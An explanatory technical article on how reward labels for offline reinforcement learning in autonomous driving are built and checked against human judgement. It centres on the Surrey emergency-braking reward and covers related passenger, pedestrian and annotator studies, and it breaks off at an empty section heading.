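# Validating human-aligned reward labels for autonomous driving, with and without human annotators

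## What is a reward label, and why does driving data lack one?

A reward label is a number that a person or a program assigns to one recorded moment of driving to grade how good the car's situation and action were. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by collecting as much reward as it can. Car makers and universities have recorded a great deal of real driving, and researchers would like to train driving systems on it, but the recordings don't include reward labels. A designer can add them by writing a formula meant to reflect how people judge safety and having a computer apply it to every frame. Researchers still have to test whether the resulting numbers match people's judgments.

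### State, action, reward and policy

*Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (Asodia, Dagda and colleagues, University of Surrey, 2025) studies a car approaching a zebra crossing while a parked van hides part of the pavement. The state, written s, is what the system observes, which here is a single greyscale image, 224 by 224 pixels, from a forward-facing camera. The action, a, is a number between −1 and 1. Positive values open the throttle and negative values apply the brake; steering is not included. A moment later the car is in a new state, s′, perhaps slower, perhaps with a pedestrian now in view. The reward, r, is a number that grades the step from s to s′ through action a. The policy is the learned rule that turns a state into an action and would eventually drive the car.

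The reward and the learning algorithm do different jobs. The reward function defines what the system should do, and the algorithm works out how to do it, as Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put it. The algorithm looks for the policy π with the highest expected total over a whole drive,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

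where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

An example with invented numbers, and with γ set to 1 for simplicity, shows how reward labels affect what an algorithm learns. Suppose a car that keeps its speed past the van earns 0.8, then 0.8, then −10 when it hits someone, for a total of −8.4. A car that brakes and waits earns 0.2, then 0, then 0.8 as it pulls away, for a total of 1.0, so braking is much better. If the designer had instead set the collision at −0.5, driving on would total 1.1, and an algorithm that works perfectly would produce a policy that hits people. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that a perfect optimiser is only as good as the measure it optimises.

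### Learning from a fixed log

Reinforcement learning usually works by trial and error. The system acts, observes the result and the reward, adjusts its policy and tries again, typically using its latest, still imperfect policy. This is dangerous on a public road. Training in a simulator avoids this danger, but policies trained there tend to do worse on real roads. Offline reinforcement learning instead learns from a fixed dataset, collected once by any method of driving, and the policy controls the car only after training ends. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends this approach when exploration is expensive, dangerous, slow or ethically impossible.

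Each record in the dataset has the form (s, a, r, s′), where s is what the car observed, a is what it did, r is the grade for that step, and s′ is what it observed next. For their simulation experiments, Asodia and colleagues collected 22,101 such records over 100 short drives.

Take away the r and the method collapses, which is easiest to see in Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms. It estimates a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. For a recorded step the estimate has to satisfy, leaving aside randomness in what happens next,

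$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a').$$

The value of braking now is the grade r for braking now plus the discounted value of the best next action. If r is missing, or zero everywhere, then Q = 0 for every state and action solves the equation, so braking and accelerating have the same value even when a pedestrian is ahead.

Imitation learning doesn't need a reward label. It treats the human driver's action in each state as correct and trains a network to output that action, so (s, a) is enough. *SSIL* (2023), a study of imitation learning for driving, used Audi's public recordings in this way, and its inputs included camera images and the human driver's steering angles. Its training frames came from two German cities and its test frames from a third.

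A system that only imitates recorded driving can't distinguish the driver's good driving from the lapses, and Asodia and colleagues note that such systems often generalise poorly to situations unlike those in the training data. Reward labels let an algorithm prefer the better recorded actions and, in principle, learn a policy better than the average driver in the log. Generalisation remains a problem, because an offline algorithm can badly misjudge actions that nobody took in the recordings (called extrapolation error) and can't test them to correct its estimates.

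That last limitation makes it more important that the labels are correct. Knox and colleagues observe that designers usually judge a reward function informally, by looking at how the policies trained on it behave and considering what in the reward might have caused any odd behaviour. When a policy is trained on a fixed log of real driving, designers can't see how it behaves until someone runs the finished policy in a car or a simulator, and a wrong label can go unnoticed until then.

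### What the recordings hold

The well-known public datasets supply most of the record (s, a, r, s′). They offer more data for the state than any current policy needs, and the next state is the next frame. *A2D2* (Geyer, Kassahun and colleagues, 2020), the Audi Autonomous Driving Dataset, contains recordings from six cameras and five LiDAR units (laser scanners that measure distance). It also includes signals from the car's internal network, among them speed, acceleration, steering angle, throttle and brake, which give the action. Geyer and colleagues suggest using these signals for reinforcement learning, citing a study of aerobatic helicopters. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) provides similar signals for a thousand 20-second scenes in Boston and Singapore. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) describes the original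 Waymo Open Dataset, which gives the vehicle's position and orientation over time, from which a researcher can work out when it slowed.

The millions of labels people added to these datasets describe what is in a scene, not how well the car drove. Waymo's trained labellers drew about 12 million boxes around vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs in the LiDAR data alone, and Audi's release assigns each pixel in 41,277 images to one of 38 classes such as road, pavement or pedestrian. The nuScenes team came a little closer to judging the driving. They hand-picked scenes partly because the traffic situation looked dangerous, and had experts write a caption for each, mentioning, for example, a jaywalker or rain, but a caption covers 20 seconds and doesn't rate the driving. All three teams built their datasets mainly for perception, which means detecting and tracking objects and doesn't involve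 a reward.

More fundamentally, driving data lacks reward labels because no sensor measures reward. A speedometer measures speed, and a box drawn around a cyclist is right or wrong, but how good a moment of driving was depends on who is judging it. Knox and colleagues list passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, residents, manufacturers and regulators among those with a stake, and add that the weight each deserves may vary by region. They also point out that much of a drive's value depends on whether the car arrives, so even someone who knows a drive went well still has to decide how much credit each moment deserves. Counting only crashes wouldn't help much, because existing recordings are mostly of ordinary driving and the label would almost never change.

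A person has to choose the reward formula for both simulated and real driving, but a simulator makes the reward easier to calculate. CARLA, the driving simulator that the Surrey team used, provides the exact distance to every pedestrian and has a virtual sensor that registers collisions, so the formula can be applied at each step. For real footage, the team proposes estimating the distance from the pedestrian's height in the image. Each record also needs a next state, which requires consecutive frames. In A2D2, the human-annotated frames are not consecutive, and the 392,556 images in continuous sequences have no annotation. A neural network must therefore find the pedestrians in those sequences before rewards can be calculated.

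Some recordings of real driving have reward labels. Asodia and colleagues cite two efforts to build such datasets, but both describe the scene as a short list of numbers instead of images, so they are unsuitable for a system that drives by camera. The nearest thing to human grades on camera data comes from Waymo. For *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected 4,021 segments of rare and difficult driving and had trained raters pick a critical moment in a segment and score three possible five-second paths from there. Each path starts with 10 points and loses two for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and one for needless braking or inefficiency. Raters may deduct more when a path has multiple faults. Waymo released these scores only for the 479 validation segments. It withheld the test scores, and the 2,037 training segments have none. The scores also cover only candidate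 paths from one moment, whereas offline reinforcement learning calls for a grade at every recorded step.

Such ratings are scarce, but models can learn from them. Poutine, an entrant in Waymo's public challenge, used a score derived from the ratings as its reward and reached 7.99 out of 10 on that score. Another entrant, AutoVLA, used a reward based on the distance to the path the car had driven, and reached 7.56. Xu and colleagues attribute Poutine's larger gain from reinforcement learning mainly to its reward. That is plausible, but the two models also differed in training data and in how they produced written reasoning, and a model trained on a score should do well on it.

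### Where labels can come from

For everything else, a researcher who wants rewards must produce them. The options in use are these:

- A designer writes a formula and a program computes it for every frame, which gives a hand-built reward; the Surrey formula, for example, adds up terms for safety, efficiency and smoothness.
- An algorithm infers a reward from demonstrations, by searching for one under which the human driver's behaviour would make sense (inverse reinforcement learning).
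- People rate moments or paths, as Waymo's raters did, or simply choose the better of two, and a program turns their answers into rewards.
- A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, looks at the frames and returns a rating.
- Someone gives zero to all the unlabelled data and mixes it with a smaller set that has real labels, a method that Yu and colleagues tested mainly on simulated robots.

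The zero-label option depends on that smaller set, since zeros alone would again leave braking and accelerating tied. Human judgement enters the other four options at different points. Raters give it directly. Demonstrations reflect it only to the extent that drivers act on what they think is right, and a vision-language model reflects whatever judgement it learned from its training data. With a hand-built reward, the designer decides once, in advance, how to judge every scene the formula will be applied to.

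### Three questions inside the word "aligned"

Asodia and colleagues describe their labels as "human-aligned". The term is common in this literature and has several meanings. It tends to conflate three questions that require different evidence.

The Surrey designers intended the car to treat a pedestrian in the road as a high risk and a pedestrian on the pavement as a low risk, so that it would slow down for people in the road but not crawl past people on the pavement. Readers can find this intention in the paper and decide whether they agree with it.

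One way to check a reward label is to test whether the code computes what the designer intended. The Surrey program decides where a pedestrian is standing by counting how many of the ten neighbouring pixels along the person's outline belong to road and how many to pavement. In one A2D2 frame, a clearly visible pedestrian is crossing in front of the car, but the program labelled the moment safe. The team suspects that the count went wrong because painted road markings are a separate class from road. If so, the program failed by its designers' own standard, and an engineer could find the error without asking anyone what counts as dangerous.

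Code without bugs can still produce a label that differs from how people would judge the same moment. Knox and colleagues discuss a published reward that penalises changing lanes. The penalty is a reasonable rule of thumb, and a program can compute it exactly, but it discourages a car from moving over to give room to a pedestrian who is behaving erratically, which most people would presumably want it to do. When the person and the program disagree, the person can also be the one who is wrong. In another A2D2 frame, the program flagged a scene in which a pedestrian, mostly hidden by a road sign, was crossing the road, but the Surrey annotator marked it as safe.

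Knox and colleagues define misalignment as a gap between what the learning algorithm does and what "the designer—or other stakeholders" consider good behaviour. Designers can state their own view, but they have to find out what other stakeholders think. In 2021, Knox and colleagues reported that they had found no research on measuring how well a reward conforms to stakeholders' interests.

The third question is validation, which means testing whether labels that claim to reflect human judgement actually do. The Surrey team's attempt used 1,315 A2D2 frames and a single human annotator, who marked only the safety flag, the yes-or-no variable that switches the formula from rewarding speed to penalising danger. The program flagged about three in ten of the 318 frames that the annotator marked unsafe. The team calls the result inconclusive because it had so little data and only one annotator,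 and asks for a larger and more varied group of annotators. But human grades are hard to obtain, as Waymo's 479 segments suggest, so there is also a practical question of how much anyone can establish about the labels' agreement with human judgement before collecting any grades.

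## How is human judgement written into a driving reward?

The Surrey method computes its hand-built reward in two steps. First, a program analyses a camera frame and sets a safety flag, c_t, to 1 if the car should put safety first and to 0 if not. A formula then calculates the reward label from the flag, the car's speed and acceleration, and the distance to a pedestrian. The designers made judgements in both steps, some of them easy to miss, and it helps to identify these before testing the reward against people's judgement.

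### The formula

Asodia and colleagues add up three terms, for safety, efficiency and smoothness:

$$r = \begin{cases} -\dfrac{\zeta v^2}{d+\epsilon} - \eta z - \xi (a \Delta t)^2 & \text{with the flag up } (c_t = 1) \\[2ex] \mu v - \xi (a \Delta t)^2 & \text{with the flag down } (c_t = 0) \end{cases}$$

Here v is the car's speed, d its distance from the pedestrian, a its acceleration and Δt the time between steps. The symbol z equals 1 when d is zero and 0 otherwise. The reward includes the safety term only when the flag is up, the efficiency term only when it is down, and the smoothness term always. The designers choose the positive weights ζ, η, μ and ξ, and the small constant ε prevents division by zero.

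Ignoring ε, the fraction in the safety term is proportional to how hard the car would have to brake to avoid reaching the pedestrian, because a car at speed v needs a steady deceleration of v²/2d to stop within distance d. Halving the speed cuts this penalty to a quarter, and halving the distance doubles it. The η part adds a fixed penalty when the distance is zero.

The efficiency term grows in proportion to speed, and the formula doesn't cap it at the speed limit. In the smoothness term, aΔt is the change in speed over one step. The formula squares this change, so it penalizes one sudden change of 1 m/s ten times as much as ten gentle changes of 0.1 m/s combined.

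A stationary car scores 0 whether the flag is up or down. Standing still is best when the flag is up, because no higher score is available, but the car does better by moving when the flag is down.

Every penalty for danger also depends on the flag. If the program fails to detect someone in the road, the formula applies no penalty for danger and rewards the car for speed, even at the moment of a collision. In the A2D2 frame where the program labelled a visible pedestrian's crossing as safe, the efficiency reward increased with the car's speed.

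### How the program sets the flag

The program starts with semantic segmentation, which assigns each pixel of an image to a class of object. The Surrey team trained a neural network for this on 20,000 images from the CARLA simulator. For every pixel, the network estimates the probability of each of 28 classes, such as pedestrian, road, pavement and vehicle. CARLA has 27 classes and counts zebra crossings as road markings. The team gave crossings their own class because they are the only markings that affect the flag.

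From the resulting map, the program works out three risk factors:

- **Where pedestrians are.** A person in the road is a high risk and a person on the pavement a low one, according to the count of nearby road and pavement pixels. If there are people in both places, the higher risk counts.
- **Whether the crossing is in clear view.** A clear crossing is a low risk and a partly hidden one a medium risk. The program doesn't work out which object hides which. If it finds a crossing and a large number of vehicle pixels, it treats the crossing as hidden.
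- **Whether a pedestrian has just disappeared.** Someone who was visible one step ago and is now gone counts as a medium risk, since they may step out again. The program keeps a ten-step record of whether it saw anyone, but the rule in the paper's first version compares only the two latest entries, so the warning lasts for a single step.

In the team's example, high risk is 1 and medium risk is 0.5. The program adds the three factors and applies a sigmoid to the total, an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the result is above 0.75, the program sets the flag.

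Asodia and colleagues call the sigmoid's output a probability, but it is calculated from risk levels that the designers set, not from accident rates. Because a sigmoid always increases, comparing its output with 0.75 is the same as comparing the total risk with a fixed cutoff. For the standard sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), the cutoff is ln 3, or about 1.1. A pedestrian in the road beside a hidden crossing has a total risk of 1.5, which gives 0.82 and raises the flag. A pedestrian in the road with no crossing in view has a total risk of 1, which gives 0.73, too low to raise the flag.

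That would be a strange result for a safety rule, and the Surrey program may not work that way. The team scales its sigmoid but doesn't report the scale, so the threshold alone doesn't show how cautious the rule is. If the program doubles the total before applying the sigmoid, the cutoff drops to about 0.55, and a pedestrian in the road is enough to raise the flag. If it triples the total, the cutoff is about 0.37, and a hidden crossing is enough, even with nobody in sight.

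None of the risk factors depends on the pedestrian's distance from the car or the car's speed, so someone in the road contributes the same risk at 50 metres as at 5. Distance is used only afterwards, when the formula sets the size of the penalty.

### Estimating distance from one camera

To get a distance from a pedestrian's height in the image, the team uses the pinhole model, which treats the camera as a tiny hole that light passes through in straight lines. If a pedestrian of height H stands at distance D and appears h pixels tall, similar triangles give

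$$D = \frac{H f}{h},$$

where f is the camera's focal length, here measured in pixels. With an invented focal length of 200 pixels and a height of 1.7 metres, a figure 34 pixels tall is 10 metres away.

A recording of a real street doesn't include the pedestrians' heights, so the program has to assume them. Suppose it assumes 1.7 metres for everyone. A child 1.1 metres tall, standing 10 metres away, would be 22 pixels tall in the image, and the program would estimate the distance as about 15.5 metres. If a parked car hid the lower half of an adult at 10 metres, only 17 pixels would be visible and the estimate would be 20 metres. Both errors make the person seem further away and so shrink the penalty, and the second is likely at an occluded crossing.

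The fixed penalty η applies only when the distance is exactly zero, but the estimate Hf/h is never zero. With the same invented numbers and an image 224 pixels high, the smallest possible estimate is about 1.5 metres, so η would never apply unless the program rounded short distances down. When a pedestrian has just disappeared, there is no height to measure, so the program needs another rule for choosing d.

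### One approach, worked through

Asodia and colleagues describe a simulated drive with heavy pedestrian traffic. About eight seconds in, the camera detects a zebra crossing partly hidden by a van, which sets the crossing risk to 0.5. At the same moment, the program detects a pedestrian in the road and sets the pedestrian risk to 1. The total of 1.5 raises the flag, and the car brakes sharply and waits. When the pedestrians leave the camera's view at about 14.5 seconds, the flag clears and the car drives on.

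The team gives no values for ζ, η, μ, ξ or ε, so calculating a reward means inventing some. Take ζ = 0.5, μ = 0.1, ξ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, with steps of 0.1 seconds, a pedestrian 10 metres away and a car braking at 4 m/s². The reward for one step at two speeds is then:

| Speed | Flag up | Flag down |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s (29 km/h) | −3.21 | +0.78 |
| 4 m/s (14 km/h) | −0.82 | +0.38 |

Raising the flag switches the better score from the faster car to the slower one. At 8 m/s, it changes the label by about 4 points, even though the car and the pedestrian are unchanged. The flag has no middle setting that allows a small trade-off between speed and risk.

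While the flag is up, going slower reduces the safety penalty at each step, whatever the weights are. Over a whole drive, though, the weights determine whether stopping gives a higher total reward than driving on. Consider a car that can either carry on at 8 m/s or brake to a halt and wait, with rewards summed over eight seconds without discounting and the flag dropping once the car is past. With the weights above, driving on totals about −125 and stopping about −38. With ζ at 0.05 instead of 0.5, driving on totals about +36 and stopping about −4, so a perfect optimiser would drive through the crossing. The η penalty doesn't prevent this, because the distance is never exactly zero at any step.

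Published results offer only hints about the real weights. In the first version of the paper, the simulated labels cluster around −2 for emergency braking and 3 for driving at the speed limit. Most labels on the A2D2 frames lie between 0 and 2 in the first version and between 0.4 and 0.9 in the January 2026 revision, although the program flagged 341 frames in both. The team must have changed the weights or rescaled the rewards between versions.

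### Where the designers' judgement enters

| Choice | Surrey setting | What it determines |
|---|---|---|
| Object classes | 28, with zebra crossings separate from other markings | What the program can tell apart in a scene |
| Risk levels | 1 for a pedestrian in the road, 0.5 for a hidden crossing | How much worse one danger is than another |
| Way of combining risks | Addition | Whether two medium risks amount to one high risk |
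| Cutoff | 0.75, after a sigmoid of unstated scale | How much risk justifies giving up speed |
| Switch | All or nothing | Whether the car can trade some speed for some safety |
| Weights | Unpublished | How long a wait is worth it to avoid a given danger |

Each of these choices answers a question on which reasonable people could differ, even the ones that look like technical details. For example, the program adds risks together, so if a hidden crossing and a pedestrian who has just disappeared from view are each a medium risk of 0.5, together they count as much as a person standing in the road. A cautious driver might agree with that weighting, but it could frustrate the people stuck behind.

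A car's choice can depend heavily on such settings. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) compares possible paths for a car in an overtaking scenario where obeying the rules, saving time and keeping people comfortable conflict. Each person involved has reasons for preferring one path or another, and an adjustable weight sets how much that person's reasons count. Small shifts in the weights were enough to change which path ranked best.

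The designers also chose to leave a pedestrian's direction and speed out of the flag, which Asodia and colleagues name as a weakness. The flag marks a person one step from the far kerb as high risk and a child running along the pavement towards the crossing as low risk, though most drivers would worry more about the child.

*Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) describes a driving reward with one term for the car and another for the pedestrian. The car's term covers collisions, reaching the goal and speed. The pedestrian's term uses the person's velocity and the direction of their goal, and it gives the car a positive reward in proportion to how fast the person is crossing in front of it. A further factor adjusts this reward for distance, because stopping very close to someone can be dangerous or make them feel unsafe.

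This reward uses more information than the Surrey formula, and it also reflects a different judgement, that the pedestrian's progress across the road is good in itself. The Surrey formula treats the pedestrian only as a danger to avoid. Under that formula, a car that stops at a comfortable distance and one that stops with its bumper almost touching the pedestrian both score 0 while they wait.

### Whose values?

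The Surrey team adapted its reward from a Stanford project on the same kind of crossing because, it said, the earlier reward took account of human values such as safety and efficiency. In *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, Thornton, Lewis and colleagues (2018) developed a way to control the car's speed and tested it in a real vehicle on a closed road.

Value sensitive design dates from the 1990s and aims to account for human values systematically throughout the design of a technology. According to *About VSD*, an online introduction to the method, designers who use it analyse both direct and indirect stakeholders. For a car, the passengers would be direct stakeholders, and a pedestrian on the crossing would be an indirect one, affected by the system without having chosen to use it. The method also distinguishes the designers' values from those of the stakeholders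 and from those that the technology explicitly supports.

Thornton and colleagues say they modified the method. They name three values that human drivers balance (safety, legality and mobility) and expect that the public "will likely judge" an autonomous vehicle by similar ones. That guess is reasonable, but their abstract mentions no survey or interviews to support it. Even if it is right, naming three values doesn't determine the weights, which set how much speed to give up for how much safety.

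In her doctoral thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (2018), Thornton used moral philosophy to help with such decisions. She matched deontological ethics, which judges actions by rules, to mathematical rules, and consequentialism, which judges them by their results, to costs that a program minimizes. Virtue ethics, which concerns good character, helped motivate the relative weights of following the path, avoiding obstacles and obeying traffic laws. She took the crosswalk design through two rounds of value sensitive design. Philosophy gives a designer reasons for a weight, which most reward designers don't offer, but it can't show that pedestrians or passengers would choose the same one.

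*Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (Thornton, 2018), an early preprint, used a simpler reward than the Surrey formula. The car earned 100 points for reaching the end of its path, lost 50 for failing to yield to a pedestrian, and lost 5 for exceeding 6 m/s when it couldn't see anyone crossing. Thornton explains the purpose of each number but doesn't report consulting drivers or pedestrians about its size. He calls the 5-point penalty orders of magnitude smaller than the cost of a collision, but the largest penalty, for failing to yield, is only ten times as big.

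Thornton's car handled hidden pedestrians differently from the Surrey program, which added up fixed risks. Her car estimated the probability that someone was crossing and updated that estimate using a pedestrian detector and a count of the areas hidden from its laser scanner. In simulation, with a pedestrian hidden behind the parked vehicle, the car slowed to about 2 m/s and got so close to the vehicle that it could no longer plan a path around it. Thornton judged this too conservative. A simpler controller, which slowed down more when more of the scene was out of view, sped up again too soon and narrowly missed the pedestrian. She concluded that the model relating the car's observations to whether someone is crossing particularly needed improvement. A reward with sensible priorities can therefore still produce driving that its designer doesn't want, and the fault may be in another part of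 the system.

### Letting people choose between rewards

Another approach is to ask people about the driving that a reward produces and use their answers to improve the reward. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) is based on the idea that people recognise good driving more easily than they can define it. GPT-4, a language model, writes reward functions as short Python programs, and people decide which ones to keep.

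Each round works like this:

1. GPT-4 writes a set of reward functions, using variables such as speed, collisions and distance to other objects.
2. A learning algorithm trains a separate driving policy on each function in AirSim, a driving simulator.
3. People watch pairs of videos, each 30 to 40 seconds long, of different policies driving. They pick the one they prefer or declare a tie, and tick boxes to show which aspects of the driving were good or need work.
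4. A program turns the choices into a score for each policy, and so for the reward function behind it. A new function stays in the pool if it scores at least as well as the average of its group.
5. GPT-4 receives some of the better functions, along with the ticked comments, and either changes one part of a function or combines parts of two.

The cycle ends after a set number of rounds, or earlier if a policy's score matches that of human-level driving.

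The scores come from the Elo system, which chess players use. In its usual form, the chance that policy A beats policy B depends on the difference between their ratings R:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

After each comparison, A's rating changes by K(S − E_A), where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and K scales the change. If K is 32 and the two policies start with equal ratings, the winner gains 16 points. It would gain nearly 32 for beating a much higher-rated policy. People only have to say which drive they prefer, so it doesn't matter if one person's 7 out of 10 is another's 5.

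In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 fixes a fault in one reward function by combining it with another. Both functions add up their parts and then limit the total to between −1 and 1. The first deducts only 1 point for a collision, so rewards for speed and other things can cancel the penalty. The second deducts 100. GPT-4's new function uses the speed and distance rewards from the first and the collision penalty from the second. The limit still brings the total after a collision up to −1, but other rewards can no longer cancel the penalty.

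Hazra and colleagues report that policies trained on these rewards nearly meet human driving standards and outperform those from other leading methods. The final reward is also a program that an engineer can read and question, unlike a neural network that learns to predict people's ratings.

The designers still choose which variables GPT-4 can use, which boxes people can tick and who watches the videos. The method also needs a simulator, because a policy has to be trained on each new reward function and then has to drive before anyone can judge it. A team with only a fixed set of recordings can't develop a reward function this way, although it could apply a finished one to recordings that contain the variables it uses.

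People's choices in REvolve also apply to half a minute of driving, while a reward label applies to a single moment. Two reward functions could produce driving that people like equally well and still give a particular frame different rewards, for example by penalising a car at different points as it approaches a crossing. A high score is evidence that a reward function leads to driving people prefer, but not that any particular label matches a person's judgement of that moment.

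## What should "aligned with human judgement" mean for a driving reward?

People can approve of how a car drives and still disagree with the labels used to train it, and a label can match one group's judgement but not another's. Anyone who calls a reward "aligned with human judgement" needs to specify whose judgement, what those people are judging and how much they know about it. At least eight standards are plausible, and each needs a different test.

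| Standard | An observation that would test the labels |
|---|---|
| The designer's stated values | Someone writes scenes whose ranking follows from the designer's description and checks that the labels fall in that order |
| An annotator's verdict on a moment | People look at one frame or short clip and mark it safe or unsafe |
| Preferences between trajectories | People pick the better of two paths from the same starting point, and that path should earn more reward |
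| What drivers do | The action in the recording should earn more than the alternatives the driver passed up |
| What passengers want | People ride in the car and rate it, and the rides they like should earn more |
| What pedestrians and cyclists accept | People cross or cycle near the car and say how safe they feel, while researchers note whether they go or wait |
| The careful and competent driver | A competent driver, or a model of one, faces the same situation, and driving that is less safe should earn less |
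| Fewer and milder crashes | Cars trained on the labels drive far enough for someone to compare their crashes with those of human drivers |

An annotator's verdict is the closest match to a reward label, because both apply to a single moment. Most of the other observations cover a whole manoeuvre or drive, and crash rates cover millions of miles. There is good evidence that these standards sometimes conflict, so a team can't simply use whichever is cheapest to test.

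### What drivers do and what passengers want

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from how people drive, which can encourage the assumption that people's driving shows how they want a car to drive. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested this assumption on 15 students in a driving simulator.

The students first drove a 9.6-mile route that included merging, changing lanes and turning at junctions. In a later session they rode as passengers through some of the same tasks, each in four styles: their own, another student's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. They didn't know that one of the styles was their own, and the researchers changed the scenery and smoothed out the quirks of the simulator's controls to keep them from recognising it. The students rated each style for everyday use and for how much it resembled their own.

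On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own, as measured by features such as the gap to the car ahead and the speed through a turn. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.012), but the test treated each student's choices on four tasks as independent data points, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. The result also depended on the task. When a slow car ahead forced a lane change, several students had left more room than the defensive car did, and the style they preferred was on average more aggressive than their own.

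The students were poor judges of their own driving. On each task, between 80% and 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to theirs, but between 46% and 67% were wrong about which style that was. The correlation between preferred style and perceived own style was 0.86, but between perceived and actual own style it was only 0.40. One student complained that the car left more room than they would have, although it was replaying their own driving. A reward inferred from these students' driving would have been wrong for them as passengers, and asking them to describe their driving wouldn't have corrected it.

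This was a small group, mostly aged 18 to 24, in a simulator that didn't move, but more recent work found a similar result. In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Shah, Weber and Luedtke let 14 people adjust an automated car's style themselves instead of choosing from a few fixed options. They chose settings that made the car drive more slowly and smoothly than they did, with larger gaps to the car in front.

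Age may matter, though. Peng, Öztürk and colleagues (2026), in *How do older passengers of automated vehicles experience comfort on road?*, review an earlier experiment in which drivers aged 25 to 35 were more comfortable with a familiar style, while those aged 65 to 84 preferred one faster than their own. For their own study, they interviewed 27 people over 60 after a 20-minute ride around Delft in a vehicle that seemed to be automated but had a hidden human driver. Based on the passengers' comments, the researchers recommend smooth, cautious driving that anticipates events and reacts to them early. The hidden drivers had instructions to drive gently throughout, so we can't tell from the interviews whether the same passengers would have liked a brisker ride.

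In another experiment in their review, passengers were generally more comfortable with gentle braking at crossings and junctions, but accepted harder braking when they understood that the car was yielding to a pedestrian who had appeared unexpectedly. The Surrey formula's smoothness term deducts the same amount for a given change in speed whether the safety flag is up or down. To match these passengers' judgements, it would have to deduct less when the car brakes for someone.

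### What people outside the car judge

Pedestrians have less reason to care about a smooth ride, and they can't choose the car's settings. In an experiment at the University of Warwick, 124 students used a keyboard to walk a pedestrian across a road in a simple computer game while an automated car approached. The car's reward at each step was

$$r = \frac{v}{v_{\max}} + \left(1 - \frac{\delta}{\delta_{\max}}\right) + \left(1 - \frac{\Delta}{2\pi}\right) - 3,$$

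where v is its speed, δ its distance from its destination and Δ how much it has just changed direction. Each of the first three terms is at most 1, so the best possible total is 0. Hitting the pedestrian ended the game and carried a separate, very large penalty.

After each encounter, the students rated the safety of the car's speed, position and steering from −3 to +3. A program used each rating to set an exponent on the matching reward term, which changed how quickly the reward rose as the car did better on that term. The researchers had already trained 125 policies, one for each combination of five settings on three terms, so the next car a student encountered could have a reward that reflected their last ratings. Each student did 50 trials in blocks of ten, and each block started from the original reward.

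Over the first ten trials, the median rating for position and steering rose from −1.33 to −0.66, which was statistically significant but remained on the unsafe side of neutral. Ratings also rose significantly within the second block but not within the last three blocks. The median was 1.67 when a human drove the car and −0.67 for the learned policies, though the researchers hadn't finished training those policies.

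The experiment shows that pedestrians' judgements can shape a reward but are hard to interpret. The students gave extreme speed ratings mostly to cars that wandered away from their destination or kept very close to a direct path, so it isn't clear that they were rating speed alone. Cars that changed direction often got poor ratings. The researchers found no link between how safe a student said the car was and how confidently the student walked, so a reward that matched the students' ratings wouldn't necessarily have matched their behaviour.

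Predictability also matters to other drivers. In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), people drove near an automated car that was merging from a slip road. One said the car "didn't know what he wanted to do", and another complained of abrupt changes in speed. The Surrey smoothness term would penalise sudden speed changes, but the formula doesn't reward a car for making its intentions clear. Cyclists would need a separate study, because a car often approaches them from behind, where they can't watch it the way a pedestrian at the kerb can.

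### Choosing between two paths

Asking people to choose between trajectories avoids some of these difficulties, because they don't have to say how much speed or steering contributed to their judgement. They still need to know what criterion to use. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually explicit definition, in which an evaluation is human-aligned if it weighs safety, progress and social norms against one another as an experienced driver would in complicated traffic.

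That definition is sensible but leaves a good deal out. It refers to experienced drivers, so the views of passengers and pedestrians count only as far as those drivers consider them. It also omits comfort. Song and colleagues set one comfort measure aside in their analysis because they consider comfort subjective and hard to assess by looking at a scene. Someone designing a bus for older passengers might reasonably put comfort first.

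Their test set also shows that what drivers do and what people prefer can differ. Each pair contains the path that a trained human driver took and an alternative from a large library of possible paths. The paper's main author, who has researched autonomous driving for more than five years, chose the better of the two without labels showing which was the human's. In pairs that traded lane-keeping against progress, the human path won 608 times out of 663. In pairs where the human had driven relatively slowly and the alternative made more progress, the human path won only 304 times out of 503. In the other 199, the main author thought the driver should have got further. Song and colleagues picked these scenes because they were difficult, so the human path would probably lose less often in ordinary driving.

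A reward that always scored the recorded path higher would therefore differ from this annotator's judgement on about 40% of the slower-driving pairs. But the annotator is one researcher, and the definition refers to experienced drivers in general. Other drivers might prefer the recorded path.

In *StyleDrive*, Hao, Jing and colleagues (2025) instead treat alignment as matching a chosen driving style. They labelled nearly 30,000 recorded scenes as aggressive, normal or conservative, using both a vision-language model and rules about features such as speed and following distance. They labelled a scene aggressive if either the model or the rules classified it that way, but conservative only if both did. Their score for automated driving applies the same safety checks to every style but adjusts other parts to the style requested.

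By this standard, two cars can drive differently through the same scene and both be perfectly aligned. Hao and colleagues describe their labels as preferences, but the labels come from how people drove. Basu and colleagues' results make it risky to assume that someone who drives aggressively wants to ride in an aggressive car. A pedestrian in front of the car also has no choice about its driving style.

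### The careful and competent driver

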